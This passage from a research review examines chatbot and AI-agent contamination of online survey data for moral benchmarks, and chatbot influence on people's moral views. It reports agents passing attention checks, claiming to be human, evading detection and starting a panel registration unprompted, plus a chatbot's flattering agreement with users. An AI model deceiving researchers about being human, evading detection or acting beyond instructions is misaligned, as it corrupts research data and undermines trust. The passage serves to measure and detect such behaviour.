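The donors may also have been unusually honest. Of the 2,884 people who met the conditions for the first donation study, only 767 completed it and handed over their histories. Workers who routinely pasted Prolific studies into ChatGPT had an obvious reason not to show the evidence to researchers on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues compared the 425 people who later shared their Prolific records with the 342 who didn't, and found almost identical levels of ChatGPT use. This suggests that the second request did little to skew the sample, but the comparison doesn't cover the people who dropped out at the first.

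Another selection effect works in the opposite direction, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with only about 63% of workers in the team's general survey of Prolific. Workers who use ChatGPT less often presumably also use it less on studies, so the rate for the whole pool could be below 1%.

In that general survey of 2,500 workers in July 2026, 11.3% of those asked directly said they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The researchers suspected that people might be embarrassed to admit this, so they gave most respondents a list experiment instead. Some saw three harmless statements, and others saw the same three plus one about using AI. Everyone reported only how many were true, so nobody had to reveal which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who had used AI, which was 14.2%.

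Both numbers look too low given the donors' data. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68.4% of weekly users have used it on a study, at least 43% of all workers should have done so. Perhaps the donors, who were experienced workers, had more opportunities to use it, or perhaps people forget. Someone who asked ChatGPT about three studies out of 1,750 may sincerely answer "no", and a list experiment wouldn't correct that because it only hides individual answers. Either way, self-reports of ever having used AI seem too unreliable for estimating how much data is affected.

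Finally, all of this is about Prolific. The 1% can't be carried over to other platforms, least of all to MTurk.

### Is the rate rising?

Sehgal and colleagues found no significant trend in contamination over more than three years. This is the best evidence available, and it counts against a steady rise since ChatGPT's release, but it is weaker evidence that the rate has been stable than it may seem.

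A few heavy users account for most of the cases, so the data contain less information than 712,930 submissions would suggest. If different workers had supplied the first and second halves of the submissions, the rate would have had to rise by roughly 80% between the halves for the difference to be significant, based on the confidence interval for the overall rate. The actual test was more sensitive than this if, as is probable, many workers contributed to both halves, but it could still have missed a moderate increase.

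The test also leaves out one of the most obvious ways for the rate to rise, which is more workers taking up ChatGPT. The researchers counted a submission only if it fell between a worker's first and last visible ChatGPT messages. This was sensible, because it stopped them from treating months without data as months without AI, but it limits the trend to people who had already started using ChatGPT. Suppose 20% of Prolific workers used ChatGPT weekly in 2023 (an invented figure), compared with 63% now, and that these users had its help on 1% of their submissions throughout. The rate among users would be flat, but the rate for the whole pool would have roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.63%.

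Workers who used ChatGPT more in daily life were also more likely to use it on studies, with the odds about doubling for each standard deviation of extra daily use. A flat trend is therefore slightly surprising, since one would expect use on studies to grow as chatbots became a habit. Perhaps heavy users were always different from other workers, in which case a general rise in chatbot use need not increase use on studies.

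Other comparisons over time are too loose to show whether the rate is rising. In Janet Xu's survey, about a third of Prolific workers reported ever using AI on open-ended questions. Sehgal's later survey asked about any kind of help, yet only 11 to 14% reported ever using AI. A real fall of that size is hard to believe, because anyone who has used AI on a study still counts as having used it. The samples probably explain part of the difference, since newer workers were more likely to report AI use in Xu's survey and Sehgal's had too few workers with under 100 approved submissions.

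On MTurk, the share of affected work seems to have risen from 33–46% of summaries in 2023 to 84% of participants in 2025, although the methods differ. This is despite the 2025 drone survey giving people less reason to use AI than the 2023 medical abstracts did. MTurk matters less for future benchmarks than for recent ones because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues.

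These data end in February 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a trend fitted to the previous three years can't rule out a sudden change.

### Why the estimates differ

| Data from | Source | Platform and task | Method | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, summarising | Text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Summer 2023 | Veselovsky and Ribeiro | Prolific, summarising | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
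| By 2024 | Janet Xu's survey, in Zulkey | Prolific, open-ended questions | Self-report | About a third of people, ever |
| By 2025 | Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, one open-ended page | Any copying or pasting | 45% of participants |
| May–July 2025 | Asher and colleagues | Prolific, three studies | Keystrokes | About 9% of participants |
| July–August 2025 | Xu and Malkin | Prolific, privacy survey | Pasting and self-report | 8% of participants |
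| July–August 2025 | Xu and Malkin | MTurk, privacy survey | Pasting and self-report | 84% of participants |
| December 2022–February 2026 | Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of study | Donated ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |
| July 2026 | Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, any study | Self-report | 11–14% of people, ever |

The unit of count alone can turn 1% into 68%, as the donated histories show. It also explains why researchers may feel that AI is everywhere. Of the 100 crowdsourcing researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 had noticed chatbot text, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. A researcher who has run twenty studies needs only one suspicious answer to be counted, so the 44% says very little about the share of bad data. (Nine of the 155 researchers who took that survey said they had used generative AI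 to fill in parts of it.)

Differences between tasks probably explain most of the remaining gap on Prolific. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, and a chatbot does it in seconds. The 1% is an average over every kind of study the workers took, including many where a chatbot would have helped little. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* likewise puts reported use near a third only for text-heavy crowd work.

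Sehgal's figures allow a rough check on whether task type alone explains the difference. Free-form answers with AI content appeared in about 0.57% of all submissions. If only one submission in five asked for free-form text, the rate among those would be about 2.9%. To match Asher and colleagues' 9%, only about one submission in sixteen could have asked for it. That seems too few, given how many surveys include a comment box, so task type probably explains a good part of the gap but not all. Other chatbots, copied text that didn't come from AI, and missing donors could explain the rest.

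The rate of chatbot use differs between platforms even for the same task. Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Prolific and MTurk, with the same entry requirements, and looked for the same signs of AI use. The rate on one platform was ten times as high as on the other, so a single figure for all online participants would mean little.

Measured rates also depend on definitions and methods. Xu and Malkin count participants who ask a chatbot only to correct an answer's grammar, because they can't distinguish this from asking it to write the whole answer. Sehgal and colleagues could see the conversations and excluded such cases. Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants all denied using AI, including those suspected of it because they had pasted text, so self-reports would have put the rate in that group at zero. Counting every paste would have made the rate too high. Across the four groups that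 could paste freely, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, while Xu and Malkin suspected 23% of AI use, nearly all of them on MTurk.

### Moral ratings and written reasons

No published study seems to have measured how often participants use chatbots on a moral task. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they asked about the ethics of using AI on surveys, but they were testing for AI agents, and the topic was AI itself. Estimates for moral judgments therefore have to come from other tasks.

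Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts are probably among the less affected kinds of answer. In the donated histories, about 0.5% of all submissions contained bounded answers with AI content, counting quiz answers and calculations as well as opinions. Nobody knows how many submissions asked for subjective ratings or choices, the category that includes moral judgments. If half did, at most about 1% of those submissions could have contained such an answer from ChatGPT, and if a quarter did, the limit would be about 2%. These limits are for weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, and the rate could be higher in moral studies than in the average subjective study.

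Participants might use chatbots less for moral judgments than for other tasks. Deciding whether it was wrong to close an elevator door on a neighbour takes a few seconds, less time than pasting the scenario into a chatbot, and there is no correct answer to worry about missing. A survey with forty long and confusing dilemmas gives participants more reason to use one. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot assistance in longer submissions, although this may be partly because a longer study leaves more time to message ChatGPT.

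Participants who use a chatbot for written answers often seem to answer multiple-choice questions themselves. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all got it right, but 15 of the 46 participants they suspected of using AI got it wrong. Those 15 are very unlikely to have asked a good chatbot for the answer, and more likely clicked without reading.

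Xu and Malkin also found that participants suspected of using AI gave significantly different answers from other participants to six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. This is weak evidence of how AI changes opinion data, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk and nearly all the other participants came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. The differences could reflect who uses MTurk, careless clicking, AI answers or all of these.

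Written moral justifications are more exposed to chatbot use. A question such as "Why was this wrong?" is much more like the open-ended questions in the 2025 studies than like summarising a medical abstract. A reasonable guess is that 3 to 9% of Prolific participants would use a chatbot to answer it. The lower figure comes from the donated histories and the upper from the keystroke records. Some of those participants will have wanted help only with the wording, so their verdicts may still be their own.

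In the earlier example, 1% contamination by AI answers inflated a model's score by 0.2 points, and 9% would inflate it by 1.8. Contamination of ratings on Prolific therefore seems low enough for most purposes, although it could still matter for close rankings and rare opinions. If close to 84% of MTurk participants are using AI, no correction would make the data useful.

The damage from a given average rate of chatbot use also depends on how many people supply the labels. If 1,000 people each rate a few dilemmas and each has a 1% chance of using a chatbot, about ten of them will, and their answers will barely affect the results. If instead five annotators label every item, as in the small pool that relabelled the ETHICS examples, there is a 95% chance that none of them uses a chatbot, but if one relies on it throughout, a fifth of all the labels will be contaminated.

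## Are AI agents already answering surveys by themselves?

An AI agent answers every question in a survey, while most participants who consult a chatbot use it for only some. If agents complete 1% of the submissions, they supply 1% of the judgments on each dilemma. Researchers have shown that agents can complete surveys convincingly, but have found very few in real samples outside MTurk. The cases found on MTurk may not be agents.

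### What agents can do

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that takes surveys as an invented person with a set age, education, income and home state. It ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, and seven of nine models in a wider comparison also gave the human answer.

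The rest of the agent's answers fitted the invented people. The rent it reported rose with income, and when playing an 88-year-old grandmother, it reported spending no time at her children's sports events because her children had grown up. It got 95.5% of US state capitals right when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who hadn't finished high school.

Westwood tried to make each completed survey believable, not to reproduce the population's spread of opinion, which a benchmark needs. One warning sign for moral questions is that the agent, whichever person it was playing, never endorsed two items on the Need for Chaos scale, which measures people's appetite for tearing down the social order. Westwood thinks the model's safety guardrails were probably involved, and a simple edit to his instructions fixed the problem. But someone who runs an agent to collect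 survey fees has no reason to make that edit, so agents would probably cause a benchmark's human data to underrepresent people with ugly opinions.

Off-the-shelf agents can do much of this too. *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* (James Martherus, 2025) reports a test in which the polling firm Morning Consult had Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, complete a survey 100 times. Operator handled all the common question types and passed every attention check. It also tended to pick the most common answer, entering vanilla or chocolate as its favourite ice cream 96% of the time. Its answers changed when the researchers assigned it a personal profile, and it rated Donald Trump much more favourably when given the profile of a white man than when given that of a Black woman. How much agents would narrow the range of opinion in a dataset therefore depends on how much effort their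 owners put into giving them varied profiles.

Westwood's best-known finding is that 10 to 52 AI respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election, according to an *Economist* article republished by Mint. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents, so that is only 0.6 to 3.3% of a sample, but the polls were close, and the false respondents would all have to back the same candidate. A saboteur could arrange that, but someone who takes surveys for money has no reason to. On moral questions, though, agents could lean the same way without anyone planning it, because chatbots tend to repeat the same verdict on a dilemma.

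### Passing one survey and surviving in a panel

In their reply to Westwood, Rothschild and colleagues argue that he proved less than his title implies. His agent filled in surveys that he gave it. To earn money on a panel with no human involved, an agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to pass checks that track each account across many studies. Prolific and CloudResearch, another company that recruits research participants, keep records of members' identities, devices and past behaviour for these checks. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, where he compares Westwood's test to robbing a piggy bank rather than a bank vault.

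Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can verify his results. That is a real problem, although releasing the code would have given fraudsters a working tool. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, gave it a prize in April 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). In May the journal rejected the critics' letter, which they then posted themselves. The rejection alone is weak evidence against the letter. A better reason for caution is that two of the critics have ties to Prolific, which sells access to the kind of panel the letter defends.

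The argument about account histories seems right for large-scale fraud, but agents can also contaminate a moral benchmark without fake accounts. A real member with a verified passport and two years of honest work can give a survey link to an agent. The account's history is genuine, so the platform would have to notice something odd about that session. Rothschild and colleagues accept that Westwood demonstrated this simpler kind of delegation.

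AI agents that can fill in a survey may also be close to joining survey panels by themselves. Martherus's team once forgot to give Operator the link to the survey. When they checked a few minutes later, it was partway through registering with a well-known online panel, though nobody had told it to join one. Starting a registration is much easier than passing an identity check.

Westwood suggests in his paper that AI fraud is occurring, but concedes that nobody has a precise measure of how common it is. He told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money. The dispute is largely about how much researchers should worry about an ability that has been demonstrated but not yet found in widespread use.

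### What researchers have found in real samples

The earliest counts found almost no AI agents. Martherus searched 30 days of Morning Consult's interviews for traces of the agent Operator and found some sign of it in about 0.01% of them. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their 250 participants in the summer of 2025. But Martherus could detect only agents that resembled Operator, and browser agents weren't widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data.

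Andrew Gordon, a staff researcher at Prolific and one of Westwood's critics, led a much larger count, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). His team recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. They checked for agents using an automated test of the environment in which each survey ran and six behavioural signs. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

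These low figures come from a fairly select group. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study used participants with high approval ratings, which probably excluded many new or fraudulent accounts. The individual samples were also modest, with 400 people in the one from MTurk. Four agents in a sample of that size would give a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%.

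Prolific paid for the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the paper's authors. It also has a financial interest in the result, because it guarantees researchers a refund of twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent, according to an open letter by its chief executive, Phelim Bradley. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't made the tool available to them. This objection is fair, and critics made a similar complaint about his own code. Running Westwood's agent against Prolific's detector would be an obvious test, but nobody seems to have done it. Westwood said he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study.

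Zhang and colleagues got much higher figures. They assembled a set of tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents, and used them in surveys on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The Association for Psychological Science reports failure rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk.

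Some of those who failed must be people. Suppose that agents always fail the tests, and that people online fail as often as people tested in person. The share of agents is then

(failure rate − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

This gives 3.7% for Prolific, 7.8% for CloudResearch and 38.5% for MTurk. The Prolific figure is still nearly four times the highest rate Gordon's team found there.

### Why the two counts disagree

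The simplest explanation is that people at home fail AI tests more often than people in a room with a researcher. If 6% of human Prolific participants fail, the tests give no evidence of agents on Prolific. That rate is plausible. Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, told the Association for Psychological Science that he expects 5 to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform, mostly because of careless people. However, whether carelessness makes someone fail an AI test depends on the test.

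Researchers have also mistaken people for bots. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in an MTurk sample came from humans. Sulik and a co-author objected that Webb and Tangney had used raw data, counted people who never finished the questionnaire, and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot. Litman's team showed MTurk workers with a history of bad data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. In 96% of cases the workers gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found real people, often with poor English, who were taking surveys for the money. These studies show that bot-like answers are weak evidence of a bot, but they ended in 2023, before capable agents were easy to get, and Litman has an interest in this conclusion too because his company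 sells cleaner samples.

The two teams also seem to have counted different things. A check of the survey's environment should catch software that operates a browser. It would presumably pass a person who uses an ordinary browser and pastes a few questions into ChatGPT, but that person's answers could resemble an agent's closely enough to fail Zhang's tests. Gordon's team found evidence of people using chatbots, especially on open-ended or difficult questions, and reported it separately from agents. Keystroke records had already suggested that about 9% of participants in some Prolific studies outsourced answers, so assisted responses alone could account for the extra failures on Prolific. Recruitment may have widened the gap further if Zhang's team was less strict about approval ratings.

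Another possibility is that Prolific's tool misses most agents. If 3.7% of Prolific participants were agents and the tool flagged at most 1% of participants, it would have to miss nearly three-quarters of the agents. In a trial before the study, it caught all 125 surveys that five agents had completed. It could still miss agents built to avoid detection, which is what Westwood worries about, but those would have to be far more common than agents that are easy to detect.

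Gordon's figures therefore seem more accurate for agents, at least among participants with good records. Zhang's are better read as an upper estimate for agents, chatbot users and careless participants combined. They are still useful for a benchmark, because all three groups make its data worse, but they don't show that agents make up 6% of Prolific.

Both teams found by far the highest rates of suspicious respondents on MTurk, but Gordon concludes that the answers his team flagged probably came from older scripted bots, which fill in forms without understanding them. He told Retraction Watch that these answers were low in consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas three AI chatbots his team ran on the same survey beat people on nearly every measure.

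Scripted bots and language models bias a benchmark score in opposite directions. In the earlier invented benchmark, a model agrees with people 70% of the time. If software supplies 16% of the answers and picks "wrong" or "acceptable" at random, the model's measured agreement falls to 66.8%. If that software is instead a language model that agrees with the tested model 90% of the time, the figure rises to 73.2%. A researcher who removes suspicious answers without knowing which kind they are can't tell whether the original score was too high or too low.

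### Agents that decline or identify themselves

One reason for the low counts may be that agents from the large AI companies often refuse to take surveys, or disclose that they are AI when they do. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their drone survey to three agents that work inside a web browser, from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity. They made 270 attempts, using three versions of the survey and several wordings of the request. Each number in the table is the count of completed surveys out of 30 attempts.

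| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Asked participants not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Blocked copying and pasting | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini declined all 90 attempts, citing the consent form's call for authentic human responses. Claude completed more than half of the ordinary surveys but none of the surveys that included a request to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of the surveys with that request, but each time it chose the option for respondents who couldn't guarantee that they would not use AI.

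The agents completed fewer surveys when told to avoid detection. When asked only to fill out the ordinary survey, Claude completed five of ten attempts and Perplexity completed all ten. When also told to answer naturally and not get caught, Claude completed three and Perplexity two.

The survey also asked participants whether they had used AI. The agents said they had in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, although they twice named ChatGPT instead of themselves. So only two of the 270 attempts produced a finished survey that didn't disclose AI use. A researcher could have removed nearly all of the agents' completed surveys by checking the answers to this question.

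In Morning Consult's test, by contrast, OpenAI's Operator answered that it was human every time the question came up, although none of the prompts had told it to lie. The question was more direct than Xu and Malkin's, which asked only about help from AI, and the later trials included no OpenAI agent, so the results don't show whether OpenAI's products have changed. Still, researchers can't count on every company's agent to disclose that it is an AI. Xu and Malkin add that users could write more detailed prompts, including instructions to lie about AI use.

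Anyone who builds an agent can also avoid the companies' browser products. Westwood's agent used a commercial OpenAI model inside his own software, and the model concealed its identity after only a general instruction to respond as a human. The refusals therefore probably deter a lazy participant who already has a browser agent installed, but do little to stop someone who sets out to defraud a panel.

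### What has changed since the spring of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a field count of agents using data from after mid-2026. Sehgal and colleagues wrote in October that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, but they were citing earlier work.

Agents have since become easier to get. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (September 2026) compares nine agents, each of which took the same survey 40 times. The agents combine open or proprietary models with open or proprietary browser-control software. The paper accepts that agents are still rare on most platforms. The usual explanation is that surveys pay too little to justify the cost of running an agent and the risk of getting caught, and Xu and Malkin likewise pointed to subscription prices and usage limits. Open agents weaken that explanation because they lower the cost and skill required.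 The paper therefore calls current prevalence a poor guide to future risk, but grants that a cheap agent is a serious threat only if it can also navigate surveys reliably and give human-like answers.

Gordon told Retraction Watch that he could once predict the next year of online sampling with some confidence, but would now hesitate to predict the next couple of months.

Amazon planned to shut down MTurk, the platform with the worst figures, on 30 September 2026. It announced the shutdown on 25 August, less than a month after closing MTurk to new customers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026). If the closure went ahead, new benchmarks can't use MTurk, though older ones such as ETHICS will keep the labels its workers supplied, most of which predate capable agents. Krista Pawloski, of the workers' group Turkopticon, said that many MTurk workers had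 already moved to competing platforms as the service declined. Bot operators have the same reason to move, so agents or scripts could become more common on a platform that looked clean in April, even if the technology doesn't improve.

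## Does everyday chatbot use change the moral judgments people give unaided?

Even a panel with no AI agents and no AI-assisted responses would still include many people who use chatbots at other times. In experiments, conversations with a chatbot have shifted people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, but those chatbots had instructions to persuade. It is much less clear how far ordinary chatbots do the same.

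### How many people ask chatbots about right and wrong

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI has since claimed more than 900 million, and The Information reported in late July 2026 that the total was close to 1 billion.

The table shows the share of U.S. adults in each age group who say they use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), along with Pew's figures from earlier years.

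| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Pew changed its question in 2026, so the last step is less certain than the others. Online panelists probably use chatbots more than the public does, since about 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT every week.

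Most everyday chatbot use has nothing to do with morals. In Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about four in ten used chatbots to look for information and one in ten for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center. A poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of adult internet users turned to chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. But that category also includes entertainment and romantic chats, as Newsday explains, so the 27% can't be used as a count of people who ask for moral advice.

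Chat logs give a better idea of how often people ask chatbots about ethical choices. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. Anthropic sorted these into nine domains. Ethics ranked below the fourth-largest domain, personal finance, which made up 11% of the guidance conversations, so fewer than 0.7% of all the conversations were mainly about an ethical choice.

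That limit leaves out a lot of moral talk. Anthropic filed each conversation under its main topic, so one in which a user asked whether his sister had treated him badly would probably count under relationships. It also excluded requests for opinions in general terms, such as "Is euthanasia wrong?" A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned ethics, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 39% chance of at least one such conversation in that year.

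### Experiments with advice on the screen

The first well-known experiment took place three weeks after ChatGPT's release. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then gave each US participant one of two trolley dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Before judging, each participant read one of ChatGPT's answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor.

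The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, it reversed the majority judgment, and it had almost as much effect when attributed to ChatGPT as when attributed to the advisor. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Yet the judgments they said they would have made depended on which answer they had read.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. People who forgot the advice, or never took it in, were presumably less swayed by it, so the average effect on everyone would be smaller than the reported one.

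*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice influences people even when the chatbot gives no reasons for it, and concludes that the difficulty of the dilemma matters more than the chatbot's arguments. In two studies with 1,925 participants, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did, although some decisions were harder to sway, especially those based on negative emotions.

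Everyday chatbot use can change the judgments people give unaided only if the influence lasts after the advice is gone. The 2025 result gives some reason to doubt that it lasts, because people who accept any suggestion when a dilemma is hard may drop it once they no longer have it in front of them.

### What remains after two weeks

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether chatbot use changes people's unaided moral judgments, using 124 Prolific participants and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers programmed one version to reason from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other to reason from total consequences. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same 20 with one of the two chatbots, in about 49 exchanges each, and judged them again. Two weeks later, they judged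 the dilemmas a third time, alone.

In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act serves the greater good, and in the other ten a similar act does too little good to justify it. The standard scoring method uses the difference to separate two inclinations:

U = P(reject harm | little good) − P(reject harm | greater good)

D = P(reject harm | greater good) / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person responds to consequences, and D measures how often they reject harm when consequences don't decide their answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and six of the ten useful ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.86.

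Immediately after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot was 0.90 standard deviations ahead on D, and the other group was 0.98 ahead on U. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. With a gap of 0.53, a random member of the rule-based group would outscore a random member of the other group on D about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The gap in D shrank by two-fifths in two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. If each gap kept shrinking at its current rate, the gaps would be about 0.31 and 0.54 a month after the conversations, but persuasion may not fade so regularly. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their second answers and stuck to them. Two weeks should weaken such memories but probably doesn't erase them all.

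A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence carried over to questions the chatbot had never raised. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including the legalisation of euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot raised D relative to a control group that had no conversation, and people with a higher D were less favourable to nearly all the policies. The researchers estimate that, by raising D, the chatbot lowered agreement with legal euthanasia by 0.22 points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.49).

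That is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on D by the link between D and opinions on the policy. It is a causal estimate only if D itself changes those opinions, and the experiment didn't randomise D directly. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no significant indirect effect on opinions about any policy. There is some evidence that influence spreads from one moral question to another, but it is much weaker than the evidence of influence on the dilemmas people discussed.

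Shorter conversations may be enough to change people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight misdeeds from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants discussed four of the misdeeds with a chatbot for five minutes each, and the chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. In the other four rounds, they talked about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

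When the chatbot urged leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it urged strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but neither change during that period was statistically significant.

The design has a more serious problem. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even without any conversation in between. Because the first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed, it always pushed in the direction that ratings would have drifted anyway. The control misdeeds can't easily reveal this drift because their average rating started near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drifts cancel. Choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem, though Teng and colleagues report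 that further analyses ruled it out.

They also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than people's, since earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But conforming to other people's opinions is quite different from arguing with someone for five minutes. A fair comparison would have some participants spend five minutes with a persuasive human.

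Together, these experiments make it likely that a chatbot can change a person's moral judgment for weeks if it argues one side. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to do that, but some still lean consistently, like the models that kept giving the same verdict on divisive Reddit dilemmas. Others agree with the user. Anthropic's automated graders found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 25% of conversations about relationships, for instance by accepting that the other person was wrong after hearing only one side. In a later test on such conversations, a newer version did this half as often. A flattering chatbot would entrench people's existing opinions, which might divide public opinion further without bringing it closer to the model's usual verdict. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

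### Why borrowed words are weak evidence

There is large-scale evidence that people pick up vocabulary from chatbots, but it doesn't address moral judgment. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and tracked their use in podcasts. A later version covers 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted talk, up to April 2026. The researchers estimated how often speakers would have used each word if ChatGPT had never appeared by combining data on other words with a similar history of use.

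Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted. Then people learned to associate the word with AI, newer models used it less, and its use fell to 15% below the estimate. Use of "meticulous" and "boast" remained elevated.

The researchers also had 496 Prolific participants play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

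The spread of chatbot vocabulary is good evidence that chatbots influence people without their noticing, but poor evidence about values. Switching from "cup" to "mug" takes no effort and commits the speaker to no position, whereas a person who comes to accept euthanasia may have to disagree with a spouse or a church. People can also adopt a chatbot's vocabulary to defend an opinion they have held for thirty years. Speakers easily drop a borrowed word when it becomes embarrassing, as they did with "delve", and this doesn't indicate a change of moral outlook. The drift in vocabulary matters more for benchmarks that record written reasons, since participants' prose may come to resemble a model's while their verdicts stay the same.

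### Whose judgment is it?

Suppose a woman spent an evening last month discussing euthanasia with a chatbot. Today, without using AI, she takes a survey that asks whether it is wrong for a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who has repeatedly asked for it. She answers "no", but would have answered "yes" before that evening.

One view is that if a chatbot changed a person's mind, her answer still belongs in the human reference, as it would if a sermon or a newspaper column had changed it. She believes the answer, could defend it to a friend, and may vote on it. A sample without chatbot users would also leave out about half of American adults and most of the young ones, so it would not represent the current public.

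Newspapers and priests disagree with one another, whereas a few companies' models give similar verdicts to hundreds of millions of people. Yakura and colleagues compare this arrangement to early broadcasting, with many listeners around a few hubs. Such uniform influence may be bad for a society without making its members' answers false. A survey of a society with one dominant church, for example, would still have recorded its members' moral opinions.

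The opposing view is that researchers compare a model with people to get a standard that the model hasn't influenced. If the woman changed her answer because of the model, the model partly caused her agreement with it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes a possible loop in which a model absorbs its users' moral leanings from text and reinforces them through its advice. Yakura and colleagues argue similarly that human speech can no longer serve as an independent reference point for models trained on it.

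The loop need not be large to matter. Suppose a share e of participants have discussed a question with a chatbot, and it won over a fraction s of those who would otherwise have disagreed with it. If people's agreement with the model would have been H without any influence, it rises by

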